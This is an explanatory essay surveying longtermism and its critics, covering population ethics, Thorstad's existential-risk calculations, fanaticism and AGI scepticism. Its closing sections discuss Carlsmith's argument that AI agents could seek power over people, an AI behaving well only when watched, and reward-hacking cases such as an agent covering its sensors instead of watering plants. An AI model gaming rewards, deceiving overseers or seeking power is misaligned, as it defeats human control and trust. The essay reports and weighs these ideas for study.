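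He is right about that, but the duty covers seven generations, or about 175 years, not a million. It also rests on a relationship, in which people received the land from their ancestors and owe it to their descendants in a condition that lets them live there. The duty doesn't require anyone to maximise anything, and a leader who sacrificed the present community to produce more descendants elsewhere would have broken it, even if the total benefit were greater.

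In a 2018 essay on climate change and science fiction, the Potawatomi philosopher Kyle Whyte writes that many Indigenous people already live in what their ancestors would have regarded as a dystopia. Settlers took their land, destroyed the ecosystems they depended on and sent their children to boarding schools. Warnings about a coming collapse can sound strange to people whose societies have been through one. They can also leave out useful knowledge, since these communities know more than most about how a culture survives collapse.

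A longtermist can accept almost all of this and still say that 175 years is too short, because nuclear waste and the loss of species last longer than seven generations. But the Haudenosaunee example shows that people can take later generations seriously without any theory about how many there will be.

### Two disputed passages

Critics of longtermism often cite a passage in Bostrom's 2002 paper. He lists disasters that include both world wars, smallpox, the Black Death and AIDS, and calls them tragic for the people immediately affected. But he writes that from the perspective of humankind as a whole, even the worst of them are "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". He says they did not much change the total of human happiness and suffering or determine the long-term fate of the species.

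Torres reads the passage as evidence that longtermism trivialises enormous suffering. In context, Bostrom is explaining why people are bad at dealing with existential risks. Humanity learned to manage floods and epidemics by trial and error, but nobody can learn from an extinction that way. His argument depends on past disasters having left survivors who could learn. He doesn't say that those disasters mattered little to their victims or that preventing the next one would be a waste.

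The reply clears Bostrom of callousness towards victims in general, but the list is still a problem. Smallpox, along with war and enslavement, killed most of the people in many societies of the Americas, and some of those societies ended. Bostrom's own classification covers such losses, since it calls a genocide local and terminal. The sea-of-life image obscures them, because adding everyone together makes the end of a people look like a dip in the total. A historian could also dispute his factual claim, given how much of the present world order came out of the Second World War.

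Nick Beckstead wrote the other passage in his 2013 doctoral thesis at Rutgers University, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*. He argues that saving a life affects not only the person saved but also, through "ripple effects", the economy and later generations. He observes that rich countries produce more innovation and have more productive workers. He says that lives in rich and poor countries matter about equally by ordinary humanitarian standards. But he had come to find it more plausible that saving a life in a rich country is substantially more important than saving one in a poor country, "other things being equal".

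Critics say this ranks people by their economic output. The ranking is especially hard to accept because some countries grew rich partly by exploiting others, so it would favour the descendants of those who gained over the descendants of those who were exploited.

Longtermists have a partial answer. Beckstead is comparing the effects of saving lives, not the worth of the people saved, and hospitals made a similar judgement when they vaccinated nurses first. His comparison also assumes that other things are equal, which they rarely are. If malaria nets save a life for $4,000 and saving one in a rich country costs $1 million, saving the second life would have to do 250 times as much good overall to be as good a use of money. It is also uncertain whether the long-term effects are good or bad. Engineers in rich countries are building the AI systems that longtermists fear most, so by longtermists'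 own reasoning some of that innovation makes the future worse.

Even so, at equal cost the reasoning would favour the richer patient, and most doctors would refuse to choose that way. Greaves and MacAskill accept side constraints against harming people, but these don't rule out that choice, because a donor who saves one stranger instead of another harms nobody.

### Successors and the end of the species

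In an essay for Salon (2023), Torres imagines that genetic engineers create, over one or two generations, a new species of posthumans who don't age and some of whom connect their brains to the internet. In time the remaining members of *Homo sapiens* die out. Torres calls this terminal extinction, because our species has ended, but not final extinction, because it has left successors. A third kind, normative extinction, would occur if the successors lacked something essential, such as consciousness.

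Torres (2025), in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, accuses many people in the AI industry of caring only about final extinction, in which humanity disappears and leaves no successors. They can say they oppose human extinction and outsiders will agree, because outsiders assume that "human" means only *Homo sapiens*, while the speakers also include whatever comes after. Torres calls this position pro-extinctionism and considers it close to mainstream in Silicon Valley.

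The point about language is a good one, because a reader who supports "protecting humanity's potential" may not know that, for Ord, this probably includes transforming humanity. The American Scholar's *The End Is Only the Beginning* quotes him as writing that reaching our full potential would probably mean "being transformed into something beyond the humanity of today". He explains that he loves humanity for its capacity to flourish, not because it is *Homo sapiens*.

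Torres's evidence for how common pro-extinctionism is varies widely in quality. The clearest case is the philosopher Derek Shiller, who argues that if our finite resources might one day support artificial creatures with better lives than ours, people should choose artificial children and "engineer our extinction". The entrepreneur Daniel Faggella held a symposium in San Francisco in 2025 about building a "worthy successor", an AI that people would gladly let run the future. The virtual-reality pioneer Jaron Lanier says he often meets AI workers who think it would be good to wipe people out. These anecdotes are telling, but nobody has counted how many people in the industry share these views.

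Other items are weaker. Torres quotes Google's co-founder Larry Page on digital life as the next step in cosmic evolution, but the words are Max Tegmark's summary of Page's position. Peter Thiel hesitated when an interviewer asked whether the human race should endure, and then said yes. Yudkowsky wrote that he would sacrifice humanity if that were the only reliable way to bring about superintelligences that cared about one another and enjoyed life. The statement is alarming, but it concerns a hypothetical choice, and he wants governments to ban the machines that could make that choice real.

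Torres separately argues that people who hope to live on by uploading their minds to computers would not survive. A self can't be copied the way a program can, because if there were two copies of you and one died, you would be both alive and dead. The upload would therefore be someone else, and uploading yourself would be an expensive form of suicide, as the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci has put it.

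The argument is good against the claim that every upload would be the same person as the original, but it may not settle whether uploading would be as bad as death. Derek Parfit thought that identity might not be what matters in survival. On his reductive view, being the same person consists only in having the right physical and psychological connections, such as memories and intentions, and two copies could each have those. Weir argues in *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism* that the usual reason for wanting to become posthuman makes sense only on the ordinary, nonreductive view, on which there is a further fact about whether the posthuman is you. This is awkward for transhumanists, because survival as a machine is easiest to believe in on the reductive view.

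Whether an upload is the same person is also a separate question from whether the species survives. If everyone uploaded and every upload was the same person, there would still be no *Homo sapiens* left. Even without uploading, evolution would probably turn our distant descendants into another species, without wronging anybody.

The most important question in Torres's Salon story is how the last members of our species die. If they choose to have fewer children and live comfortably, it is hard to say who has been wronged, though something of value may be lost. If the posthumans buy up the land and food, they dispossess the remaining humans, as has happened to many groups before. People who want to remain as they are need some assurance that a utopia will have room for them. Brennan therefore understates the dispute in thinking that Torres and the longtermists disagree only about what utopia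 should look like, since both sides care about future people.

### Dignity

Pope Leo XIV's May 2026 encyclical *Magnifica humanitas* adds a critique based on human dignity. The Vatican had applied that principle to AI in January 2025 in *Antiqua et nova*, a note from two of its offices. According to the note, a person's worth comes from being created in the image of God and doesn't depend on skills, cognitive achievements or individual success.

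If worth doesn't depend on ability, Shiller's argument fails at the start, because a more capable or happier being would not make an existing person replaceable, just as a more gifted child would give parents no reason to replace their own. The principle also counts against ranking lives by their ripple effects, and it protects disabled people without requiring anyone to show first that their lives contain as much happiness as other people's.

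People who don't believe in God can hold a similar view. Kant thought that persons have a dignity with no equivalent. Neither version justifies ignoring the future. Pope Francis wrote in his 2015 encyclical *Laudato si'* that solidarity between generations is a basic question of justice. A machine that could suffer would be a harder case for the religious version. If dignity belongs only to human beings, the principle gives little guidance on what people would owe the machine.

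### How far the reply goes

Longtermists reply that they are the ones speaking for an excluded group, people not yet born. Unborn people can't vote, protest or publish papers, and every living person, rich or poor, has some power over them, with none in return. On this view, a critic who asks whose interests are missing should start with the interests of the unborn.

Brennan supports the reply with the example of climate change. Most of the people climate change will harm don't exist yet, and this was even more true in the late 1980s, when the modern consensus on it was forming. Higher petrol prices hurt drivers who already have to choose between fuel and food. If only living people mattered, it would be hard to justify asking them to pay so that an island stays above water a century from now.

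That refutes any critic who says future people are imaginary and so don't count. It isn't a problem for Whyte or the Haudenosaunee tradition, or for Torres, who also cares about future people. Climate policy also needs much weaker assumptions than longtermism does. It only has to assume that people in 2126 will want food, drinkable water and a stable coast, which is about as safe as an assumption can be. It doesn't require a view on whether they should settle the galaxy or exist as digital minds.

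Future people need representatives, but the further in the future they live, the more freely those representatives can decide what they would want. Future people can't object, for example, when someone claims they would have wanted AGI sooner. A child's guardian has similar power, but courts can remove a guardian who has a conflict of interest.

Ord's long reflection is meant to answer this worry by leaving the choice of a future to a wiser and safer humanity, and it partly does. But someone has to decide in the meantime what counts as keeping options open, and under Bostrom's scheme the contented farmers are already classed as a failure.

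Effective altruists also point to what they fund. GiveWell, a charity evaluator close to the movement, directs hundreds of millions of dollars a year to programmes such as malaria nets and vitamin A supplements, most of them in Africa. Few of the movement's critics have done as much for people in poor countries. Brennan argues that large funders do more good by taking the easiest opportunities in many causes than by exhausting those in one. Brennan adds that what helps people now usually helps later as well, since a world with fewer wars and healthier, better-educated people will cope better with future problems.

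This is strong evidence against the charge that effective altruists don't care about the living poor. But the orchard argument supports spending on global health only while it remains good value. Someone who thinks rich countries took wealth from poor ones will say that some of that money is owed to them, and that a debtor can't spend it on a better opportunity instead. Expected-value reasoning compares future outcomes, so it doesn't naturally account for past debts, although a longtermist could add repayment as a moral constraint, much as Greaves and MacAskill do with the prohibition on serious harm.

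Brennan concedes the complaint about who has taken part in the discussion, and would like to hear more about the future from people who didn't spend their teens immersed in science fiction.

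## How much should future people weigh?

Even if everyone agreed that the interests of people not yet born matter, a donor choosing between malaria nets and AI safety would still face questions that philosophers disagree about. She would need to know whether bringing more happy people into existence makes the world better, and how many of them are likely to exist if humanity survives this century. She would also need some reason to think that her money changes the odds of survival.

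### Making people happy and making happy people

If a couple could have a happy child and decide not to, almost nobody thinks they have wronged the child, because no such child exists. Total utilitarians can accept this because they hold that an outcome can be worse without being worse for anyone in particular. In their view, one more happy life makes the world better if nobody else is made worse off.

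Some people hold a person-affecting view, which the philosopher Jan Narveson expressed in 1973 when he wrote that he was for making people happy but neutral about making happy people. Thorstad notes in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that someone with this view can deny that a future without humanity would be a catastrophe.

If a disaster killed all eight billion people alive today, total utilitarians and people who hold a person-affecting view would both count the deaths. Total utilitarians would also count every happy life that would have followed. Even with 10^14 future lives, the lowest estimate that Greaves and MacAskill tested, the lost future would outweigh the deaths by more than ten thousand to one. On a person-affecting view, the lost future adds nothing to how bad the disaster is. If everyone instead freely stopped having children and died in old age, someone with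 a person-affecting view would find little to regret except the last generation's loneliness and the end of projects that people had hoped would outlive them.

Nearly everyone thinks it would be wrong to conceive a child who would live in constant agony, but the person-affecting view has trouble explaining why. If a happy life that never starts is no loss, it is hard to see why a miserable one that does start is a harm. Johann Frick answers by comparing procreation to promising. People have good reason not to make a promise they will break, but no reason to make promises just so that they can keep them.

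The other difficulty is Derek Parfit's non-identity problem. Suppose a government uses up a country's resources. The policy changes where people work and whom they meet, so after two centuries it has changed who exists. The people alive then can't say the policy made them worse off, because without it they would never have been born. Most people still think the government did something wrong.

Total utilitarianism has a famous problem of its own, which Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. It implies that for any world of very happy people, some much larger world would be better, even if life there is barely worth living. Parfit showed that people can reach the same conclusion without assuming total utilitarianism.

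| World | People | Welfare of each |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 billion | 100 |
| A+ | The same 10 billion, plus 10 billion others | 100 and 40 |
| B | 20 billion | 75 |

A+ seems no worse than A, since it only adds people whose lives are worth living. B seems better than A+, since it has more welfare and shares it equally. So B seems better than A, and repeating the steps leads to an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living.

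One way to avoid the repugnant conclusion is to count an extra life as good only if its welfare is above some critical level, say 20. Adding ten billion people at a welfare of 10 then makes the world worse by 100 billion units. Adding one billion people in misery, at minus 50, makes it worse by only 70 billion, so on this view it is better to add the miserable people. The Swedish philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has proved that no theory of population can satisfy all of a short list of conditions that nearly everyone finds plausible. Since every view has some result that is hard to accept, the repugnant conclusion alone is a weak reason to reject the total view.

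Longtermists don't need to accept the repugnant conclusion, because a critical-level theory also counts the absence of future people as a great loss if they would live well. But their argument does need the claim that happy lives add value, which Narveson's neutrality denies. Frick takes a position in between. He denies that more happy lives make the world better, but thinks humanity is valuable in itself and that people should want it to survive. His argument gives a reason to prevent extinction, but that reason doesn't become a trillion times stronger if the galaxy has room for a trillion times more people.

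### What a safer century is worth

David Thorstad grants longtermists the total view and the use of expected value, and then disputes their calculations. In *High risk, low reward*, which he published in 2023, he begins with a simple model that he credits to Ord. Every century of human life has the same value *v*, every century carries the same risk *r* of extinction, and nothing of value follows extinction. The chance of surviving *i* centuries is (1 − *r*)^*i*, so the expected value of the future is

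*V* = *v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

The future is worth five centuries like this one if existential risk stays at Ord's figure of one in six per century, and 999 if it stays at 0.1%.

Now suppose someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f* and leaves later centuries as they were. The chance of surviving this century rises by *fr*. Survivors get this century, worth *v*, and then a future worth *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*, which together come to *v*/*r*. The gain is therefore

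*fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*

For a given *f*, the expected gain doesn't depend on *r*. When *r* is high, there is more danger to remove, but survivors have a shorter future ahead of them, and the two effects cancel exactly. If *r* is one in six and *f* is 10%, the chance of surviving this century rises from 83.3% to 85%, an increase of one sixtieth. Survivors can expect six centuries, so the expected gain is a sixtieth of that, or a tenth of a century.

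If ten billion people live in each century, a tenth of a century is still worth a billion lives. At $4,000 a life, the price at which malaria nets save one, that would justify spending $4 trillion. But this is far below the astronomical sums that longtermists usually work with, and an action that removes a trillionth of the risk gains only a trillionth of a century.

Thorstad also finds that believing in high risk can weaken the case for reducing it. If an action lowers this century's risk by a fixed number of percentage points *f*, its value is *fv*/*r*, where *v* is the value of a century and *r* is the risk per century. Removing a tenth of a percentage point is therefore worth a hundred times more when the risk is 0.2% than when it is 20%. Reducing risk in later centuries too helps less than one might expect. Lowering the risk in every century from 20% to 18% adds only five-ninths of the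 value of one century.

He then considers cases where later centuries are worth more. If value grows in proportion to time, so that the hundredth century is worth a hundred times as much as the first, the 10% cut at a risk of one in six gains 0.6 centuries of value. If value grows with the square of time, the cut gains 6.6. At a risk of 0.2%, the gains are 50 and about 50,000 centuries.

A commenter on *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, a version of the argument on the Effective Altruism Forum, thought even this growth was too slow. In the commenter's view, a civilisation that used much more of the sun's energy could soon make each century at least a billion times as valuable as this one. If that began next century, the 10% cut would be worth about 83 million present centuries, even if the risk stayed at one in six. Thorstad replied that he hadn't modelled a rapid rise that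 later levels off, and invited the commenter to do so. His result is therefore secure only if *v* stays within a few orders of magnitude of its present value.

### Will the danger pass?

The usual reply is that risk will not stay high. Rethink Priorities, a research group that compares causes, examines the "time of perils" hypothesis in its report *Charting the precipice*. According to this hypothesis, existential risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives the present period. The astronomer Carl Sagan popularised the phrase "time of perils".

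If the danger falls to one in a million per century after this century, survivors could expect a million centuries instead of six. A sixtieth of that is about 16,700 centuries. Even if this hypothesis has only a 1% chance of being true, the expected gain is still about 167 centuries, well over a thousand times the tenth of a century in the simple model.

The length of the dangerous period matters too. If it lasts *N* centuries and later centuries carry a lower risk, Thorstad's formula for the gain is

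*fv*[1 − (1 − *r*)^*N*] + *fr*(1 − *r*)^(*N* − 1) × *V*(safe)

where *V*(safe) is the expected value of the future once the danger has passed. The table shows what a 10% cut in this century's risk gains, in centuries, if the risk is 20% a century until then. The first three rows are Thorstad's, and the last applies his formula to a lower risk.

| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
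|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 27 | 3 | 0.1 |
| 0.0001% | 16,000 | 8,200 | 2,700 | 290 | 0.5 |

After 50 dangerous centuries, almost nobody is left to benefit from even complete safety. Thorstad compares a person who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of one weekend with someone who faces the same odds every day for a year. The first should do everything possible to survive until Monday, while the second should probably try to enjoy the time left.

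So longtermists who believe that risk is high need it to fall soon, substantially and permanently. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser. Thorstad finds that this lacks detail, and he tests it using the example of international unity. If a country with 5% of the world's people merged into a world government, the number of people its leaders care about would grow by a factor of 20. For China or India, which each have more than 15%, the factor would be less than seven. That would help, but the hypothesis requires risk to fall by a factor of many thousands.

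Leopold Aschenbrenner offers an economic argument that Thorstad considers one of the best. As people get richer, they value extra consumption less and staying alive more, so they should spend a growing share of their income on safety. In his model, risk rises for a while and then falls towards zero. Thorstad objects that consumption drives the risk in this model, while the people most worried about extinction fear new technology. Safety research can also be dangerous, since a rocket that can push an asteroid away from Earth can push one towards it. The model also assumes that societies spend the best possible amount on safety, although each country would prefer to let others pay.

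Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from all natural causes this century at one in ten thousand, compared with one in six from all causes. An engineered disease could travel to Mars with the settlers. Colonies light years apart would be much safer, but humanity is thousands of years from building them.

Thorstad defers the argument that matters most in the AGI debate. Bostrom and others think that a well-designed superintelligence could manage every other risk and so end the time of perils. If so, superintelligence would be both the greatest danger of this century and the reason all later centuries are safe. A longtermist who believes this has a strong reason to want AGI built carefully and a weaker reason to want it never built. Thorstad fairly says that the question is too large for one paper,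 but he has therefore not answered the version of the time of perils hypothesis that many AI researchers hold.

Commenters in the forum discussion debated how much credence the hypothesis deserves without such an argument. One pointed out that humanity's long history shows that risk used to be low. The commenter argued that high risk now would already be surprising, and that a later return to normal wouldn't be much more surprising, just as people often recover from dangerous illnesses. Another replied that risk might rise and fall repeatedly, or drift with no pattern, and that technology doesn't behave like an illness. The first commenter accepted that this was a serious omission.

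The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell thinks Thorstad asks for too much. Thorstad called the arguments for the time of perils inconclusive, but Chappell argues that even a 1% chance of enormous stakes makes the expected stakes enormous. Thorstad answered in December 2025 in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)* that naming a claim isn't a reason to give it a 1% probability. He invented a "time of carols", in which everyone in the future has to listen to Christmas carols forever, and said he would give it a probability below 10^-100. The time of perils combines several strong claims: that risk is very high now, that it will soon drop by four or five orders of magnitude, and that it will then stay low for perhaps a million years or more.

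Chappell replied in the comments that the carols are nowhere near as credible, and that he had only been explaining how expected value works. He is right about the logic, because showing that a hypothesis is unproven doesn't make its probability negligible, but Thorstad is right that the probability then needs a defence. In the one-in-six example, a credence of about one in 167,000 in the time of perils is enough to double the value of the 10% cut. Thorstad says it isn't obvious whether the right credence is near 1%, 10^-5 or 10^-15. The hypothesis would still matter at 10^-5 but would add almost nothing at 10^-15.

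A model with one risk figure per century may also be too coarse for AI. Rethink Priorities' *How bad would human extinction be?* extends Ord's model partly because that model can't represent anything that happens in less than a century.

### Recalculating the future

Thorstad applies this reasoning to published estimates in a second paper, *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), which the journal *Ethics* published the following year under a slightly shorter title. He starts with Bostrom's claim that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth 100 million lives. Bostrom's figure assumes that avoiding catastrophe means surviving for a billion years, or ten million centuries. Even a 10^-8 chance of surviving that long requires an average risk of about 1.8 in a million per century (Thorstad gives 1.6), roughly a hundred thousand times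 lower than Ord's estimate for this century.

In comments on the forum's copy of *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Ord replies that the person who reduces today's risk doesn't also have to make the next ten million centuries safe. There only has to be some chance that they will be safe anyway, and Ord thinks one in a million would do. He points out that the nautilus, a shelled relative of the squid, has survived for about 500 million years. The comparison is weak, however, because nautiluses don't develop technology, and most of the risk that worries Ord comes from human technology.

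Thorstad also recalculates the number of future lives on the assumption that risk stays constant.

| Scenario | Original estimate | Risk of 20% a century | Risk of 0.1% a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth only (Bostrom) | 10^16 | 4 × 10^9 | 10^12 |
| Earth only (Greaves and MacAskill) | 10^14 | 4 × 10^10 | 10^13 |
| Milky Way (Greaves and MacAskill) | 10^36 | 4 × 10^25 | 10^28 |

These figures can be applied to Greaves and MacAskill's comparison, in which $100 spent on AI safety has a one-in-a-trillion chance of preventing catastrophe. With 4 × 10^10 future lives at stake, that spending saves 0.04 lives in expectation, compared with 0.025 for malaria nets. AI safety still saves more, but its advantage falls from a factor of 4,000 to less than two, and the uncertainty about what safety spending achieves is far larger than that.

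Thorstad's longest worked example concerns biosecurity. In 2017 Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated the cost per year of life saved if $250 billion were spent to cut the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1%. They assumed that Earth would otherwise have a population of ten billion for a million years, and they used three estimates of how often such catastrophes would happen. Thorstad accounted for the chance that something else ends humanity first. He then assumed that the money makes only this century safer. The table gives dollars per year of life saved.

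| Catastrophes expected per century | Original estimate | Total risk of 20% a century | Also, only this century made safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 to 0.02 | 5 or less | 50 to 200 | 250 to 1,000 |
| 0.00005 to 0.00014 | 18 to 50 | 7,100 to 20,000 | 35,000 to 100,000 |
| 0.0000016 to 0.00008 | 31 to 1,600 | 12,500 to 625,000 | 60,000 to 3.1 million |

Good global health charities save a year of life for about $100. Most of the original cost estimates are lower than that, but most of the corrected ones are not. That result depends on the pessimistic assumption that total risk is 20% a century. If total risk is 1% a century and the most alarming estimate of biological risk is right, the cost in the last column is about $25 to $50, again lower than the charities' cost.

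The remaining correction is to the number of future births. Longtermists often estimate how many people a planet could support, while demographers estimate how many it is likely to have. Women now have about 2.3 children each on average, compared with more than five in 1965, and the average is below two in most rich countries. The economists Michael Geruso and Dean Spears project that if the global average settles at 1.66, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born, even if no catastrophe happens. With that many future people, $100 of AI safety work would save 0.02 to 0.03 lives, about the same as $100 spent on bed nets.

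Some religious groups still have large families and could in time make up most of the population. Thorstad replies that their birth rates are falling too, and that children often don't follow their parents' example. Technology might make raising children easier, but washing machines and shorter working hours haven't stopped birth rates from falling. These are good reasons to doubt a recovery this century, but much weaker reasons to expect none in ten thousand years. The projection also doesn't cover digital minds, whose makers could copy them at will.

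Space settlement doesn't remove the problem. The philosopher Christian Tarsney modelled a civilisation that spreads at a tenth of the speed of light. In his model, a million dollars spent on survival does more good than the same sum spent on global health as long as extinction risk stays below about 1.3% a century. Thorstad assumes that settlers take a thousand years to fill each new planet before moving on, which slows the expansion by a factor of 20. The risk then has to be below about 0.15% a century.

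Ord objects to calling any of this a mistake. He thinks Thorstad has replaced one set of modelling assumptions with another, and that adding scenarios of permanent population decline would barely change the average, because most of it comes from the unlikely, enormous futures. He agrees that persistently high risk would greatly reduce the value of lowering it for one century, and says he made the same point in *The Precipice*. He also praises Thorstad's observation that each generation would have to keep risk low for the sake of later ones it can't control. Ord has suggested a constitution for humanity that gives every generation a share of a limited risk budget. But if the value comes mostly from the unlikely futures, the case depends on how people should treat small probabilities.

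### Pascal's mugger

In 2009, Bostrom told a story to illustrate a problem that Yudkowsky had earlier named "Pascal's mugging". An unarmed stranger stops Blaise Pascal in an alley and asks for his wallet, promising to return tomorrow with something worth far more. Pascal doesn't believe him. The stranger asks what odds Pascal would give, then raises the promised reward until the expected value favours handing over the wallet.

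An obvious defence is to ignore probabilities below some threshold. The Marquis de Condorcet put it at about one in 100,000 and the mathematician Émile Borel at one in a million. The philosopher Bradley Monton more recently suggested about 5 × 10^-16. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, a billion-dollar AI safety programme has a one-in-100,000 chance of averting catastrophe, which is at Condorcet's threshold and above Borel's. A donor who gives $10,000 has a one-in-ten-billion chance, which is below both but well above Monton's. Whether she should ignore that chance also depends on whether she considers her gift alone or as part of the programme, which suggests that a threshold is too crude.

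Hayden Wilkinson's *In Defence of Fanaticism* (2022) argues that expected value is right even in cases like these. A 99% chance of saving ten thousand people seems better than saving a thousand for certain. A 98% chance of saving a hundred thousand seems better still. Each further step multiplies the number of people by ten and lowers the probability by a hundredth of itself, so after about 2,750 steps the chance of saving anyone is one in a trillion. If each option is better than the one before, the last must be better than saving a thousand people for certain. Someone who rejects that conclusion has to find a step where saving ten times as many people isn't worth a 1% lower chance, or deny that "better than" is transitive.

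Both ways of avoiding fanaticism are uncomfortable, but so is letting a thousand people die for a gamble that will almost certainly fail. Wilkinson shows that rejecting fanaticism has uncomfortable implications, but not that everyone has to find them worse than the implications of accepting it.

Greaves and MacAskill reply that society doesn't face odds this small. Thorstad thinks this stops being true once the other doubts are included. A one-in-100,000 chance becomes one in ten million after multiplying by a 1% credence in the time of perils, and one in a billion after multiplying by another 1% credence that the future population will be very large. Doubts about total utilitarianism and fanaticism reduce it further. With 10^14 future lives, two 1% discounts leave AI safety saving an expected 0.01 lives per $100, compared with 0.025 for malaria nets. With 10^52, AI safety would still save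 more lives than malaria nets if the probability fell by dozens of orders of magnitude, but the argument would then rely on a huge payoff to make up for a tiny probability, as the mugger's does.

### Acting in the dark

Driving to work can delay someone at a crossing, which can change when they get home and which child they conceive. The driver might therefore cause or prevent the birth of a future tyrant, and can't know which. Hilary Greaves argues that this sort of ignorance is harmless because there is no more reason to expect the tyrant than someone who would have stopped him, so the possibilities cancel out.

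She worries more about cases in which people have real reasons to expect both good and bad lasting effects. AI safety research may make a dangerous system less likely to kill anyone. It may also make AI more reliable and so more profitable, which would make dangerous systems arrive sooner. Nobody knows how to weigh these effects, and it isn't obvious that a donor should settle on a single number.

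The long-term effects of malaria nets are also hard to foresee. Saving a child's life affects population, economic growth and emissions for centuries, and if those effects matter more than the child's own life, nobody can be sure the nets do good overall. In his 2021 paper *Maximal Cluelessness*, Andreas Mogensen argued that someone who accepts this may be unable to say that a malaria charity is better than one that grants wishes to sick children. So cluelessness favours present causes only if people are justified in giving less weight to effects they can't foresee.

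Longtermists have hoped that extinction would be an exception, since its effects are certain and permanent. A forum post argues that reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically valuable, because the benefits would probably fade with time, as the effects of health programmes seem to within decades. The comparison doesn't quite work, because a person saved from malaria eventually dies, while a species saved from extinction can keep reproducing. But the benefit does fade if another catastrophe is likely to follow.

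Thorstad's more general worry is that if careful people overlooked background risk and birth rates when they valued the future, they have probably overlooked other things too, and nobody knows whether those would raise or lower the estimate. A longtermist can reply that this is true of any difficult estimate and that people still have to act. This reply is reasonable when choosing among safety projects, but it gives less support to a claim that one cause is a million times better than another.

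### What evidence could settle

The answer depends partly on birth rates. If they rise back above two children per woman in countries where they have been low for generations, the projection of 20 to 30 billion future people will look wrong. Digital minds could change the total far more, but there is still no accepted test for whether a computer is conscious.

The time of perils hypothesis is harder to test, because people could fully confirm it only by surviving the period. They can still check whether societies handle a dangerous technology better the longer they have it. Useful evidence would include the rate of nuclear near misses and laboratory leaks over several decades, and whether methods for controlling AI keep working as systems become more capable. A demonstration that a superintelligence could reliably prevent other disasters would raise the hypothesis's probability most, though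 by then the greatest risk might already have passed.

No observation could settle whether it is a loss when a happy life never begins, or how small a chance a person may reasonably ignore. Philosophers can work out what each answer commits people to, as Parfit, Arrhenius and Wilkinson have done, but two people who understand all the drawbacks can still choose different answers. Two donors who agree on every probability could therefore give to different causes, because one thinks the trillions of people who might be born count in full and the other thinks no one loses anything if they are never born.

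## Is the danger speculative, and does worrying about it require longtermism?

If AI might soon kill the people alive today, a donor could want to prevent that without deciding how much future people count. She would still need to estimate roughly how likely such a disaster is and judge whether saving living people is enough to justify the cost. Many sceptics think nobody has shown that the danger is likely.

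### A goal that nobody has defined

Sceptics often start by questioning the term "AGI". *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) argues that intelligence, like health, is a thick concept, meaning one that both describes something and judges it. Anyone who defines such a concept has to decide what to value, so definitions of AGI conflict partly because the people who wrote them value different things. OpenAI's definition is based on paid work. Mustafa Suleyman proposed a test in which an AI has several months to turn $100,000 into $1 million. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak wanted a machine to go into an average American home and make coffee, which a trading program that passed Suleyman's test might be unable to do.

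Blili-Hamelin and colleagues add that a vague goal leads to weak science. If nobody has said what would count as failure, no experiment can refute the claim that a model has moved closer to AGI. Researchers chase high scores on popular tests, though these may be a poor guide to how a model performs in ordinary use. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also accept Gebru and Torres's point that engineers can't properly test a system meant to do anything.

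These are good reasons to distrust a company that announces AGI is two years away. They are weaker reasons to dismiss the fear of extinction, because people can state that fear without using the term "AGI". The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, for example, writes about systems that can plan, strategise and outperform people in important domains. If nobody can test a general-purpose system for safety, that is also a reason to worry about companies building one.

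### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that AI may matter as much as electricity did. But electricity took decades to transform factories, because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to be similarly slow, because although laboratories may invent new methods quickly, people and organisations take much longer to turn them into useful products and adopt them, especially where mistakes are dangerous.

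They regard a catastrophe caused by an AI with the wrong goals as speculative. They argue that an AI that interpreted instructions literally enough to destroy the world to make paperclips would first make many smaller, expensive mistakes, and its owners would then not give it more authority. They therefore prefer policies that make society more resilient, such as better defences against cyberattacks, to policies that restrict who can build AI.

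Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends on organisations withholding power from an AI system until it has earned their trust. Competition discourages this, since a company that waits may lose customers to one that doesn't. A system that behaved well only when people were watching could also gain trust it didn't deserve. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that regulators already make airlines and drug companies wait, but their argument then depends on regulators doing the same for AI.

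### Would an AI seek power?

Carlsmith set out the best-known argument for catastrophe as a series of claims. By 2070, it will be possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents, meaning systems that pursue goals by acting in the world, and there will be strong incentives to build them. Building agents with the right goals will be much harder than building agents that merely look good enough to use. Some of the badly aligned agents will seek power over people until humanity has lost control entirely, which would be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith put the chance that all these claims are true at more than 10%.

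Many writers argue that because power would help an agent achieve almost any goal, almost any capable agent will pursue it. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad objects that agents usually have several goals and won't sacrifice all the others for one. Money would help him do many things he wants, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Anyone who predicts a catastrophe has to show that AI agents would want power enough to permanently disempower humanity to get it.

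People who expect this often point to training that went wrong. One agent, rewarded when it saw few dry tomato plants, put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. Another learned to open chests with keys, then collected keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad accepts that such failures will continue, but notes that many of the examples involve very simple systems and that none comes close to a willingness to sacrifice humanity. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine it was a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, its answer was no, with an explanation of why that would be wrong.

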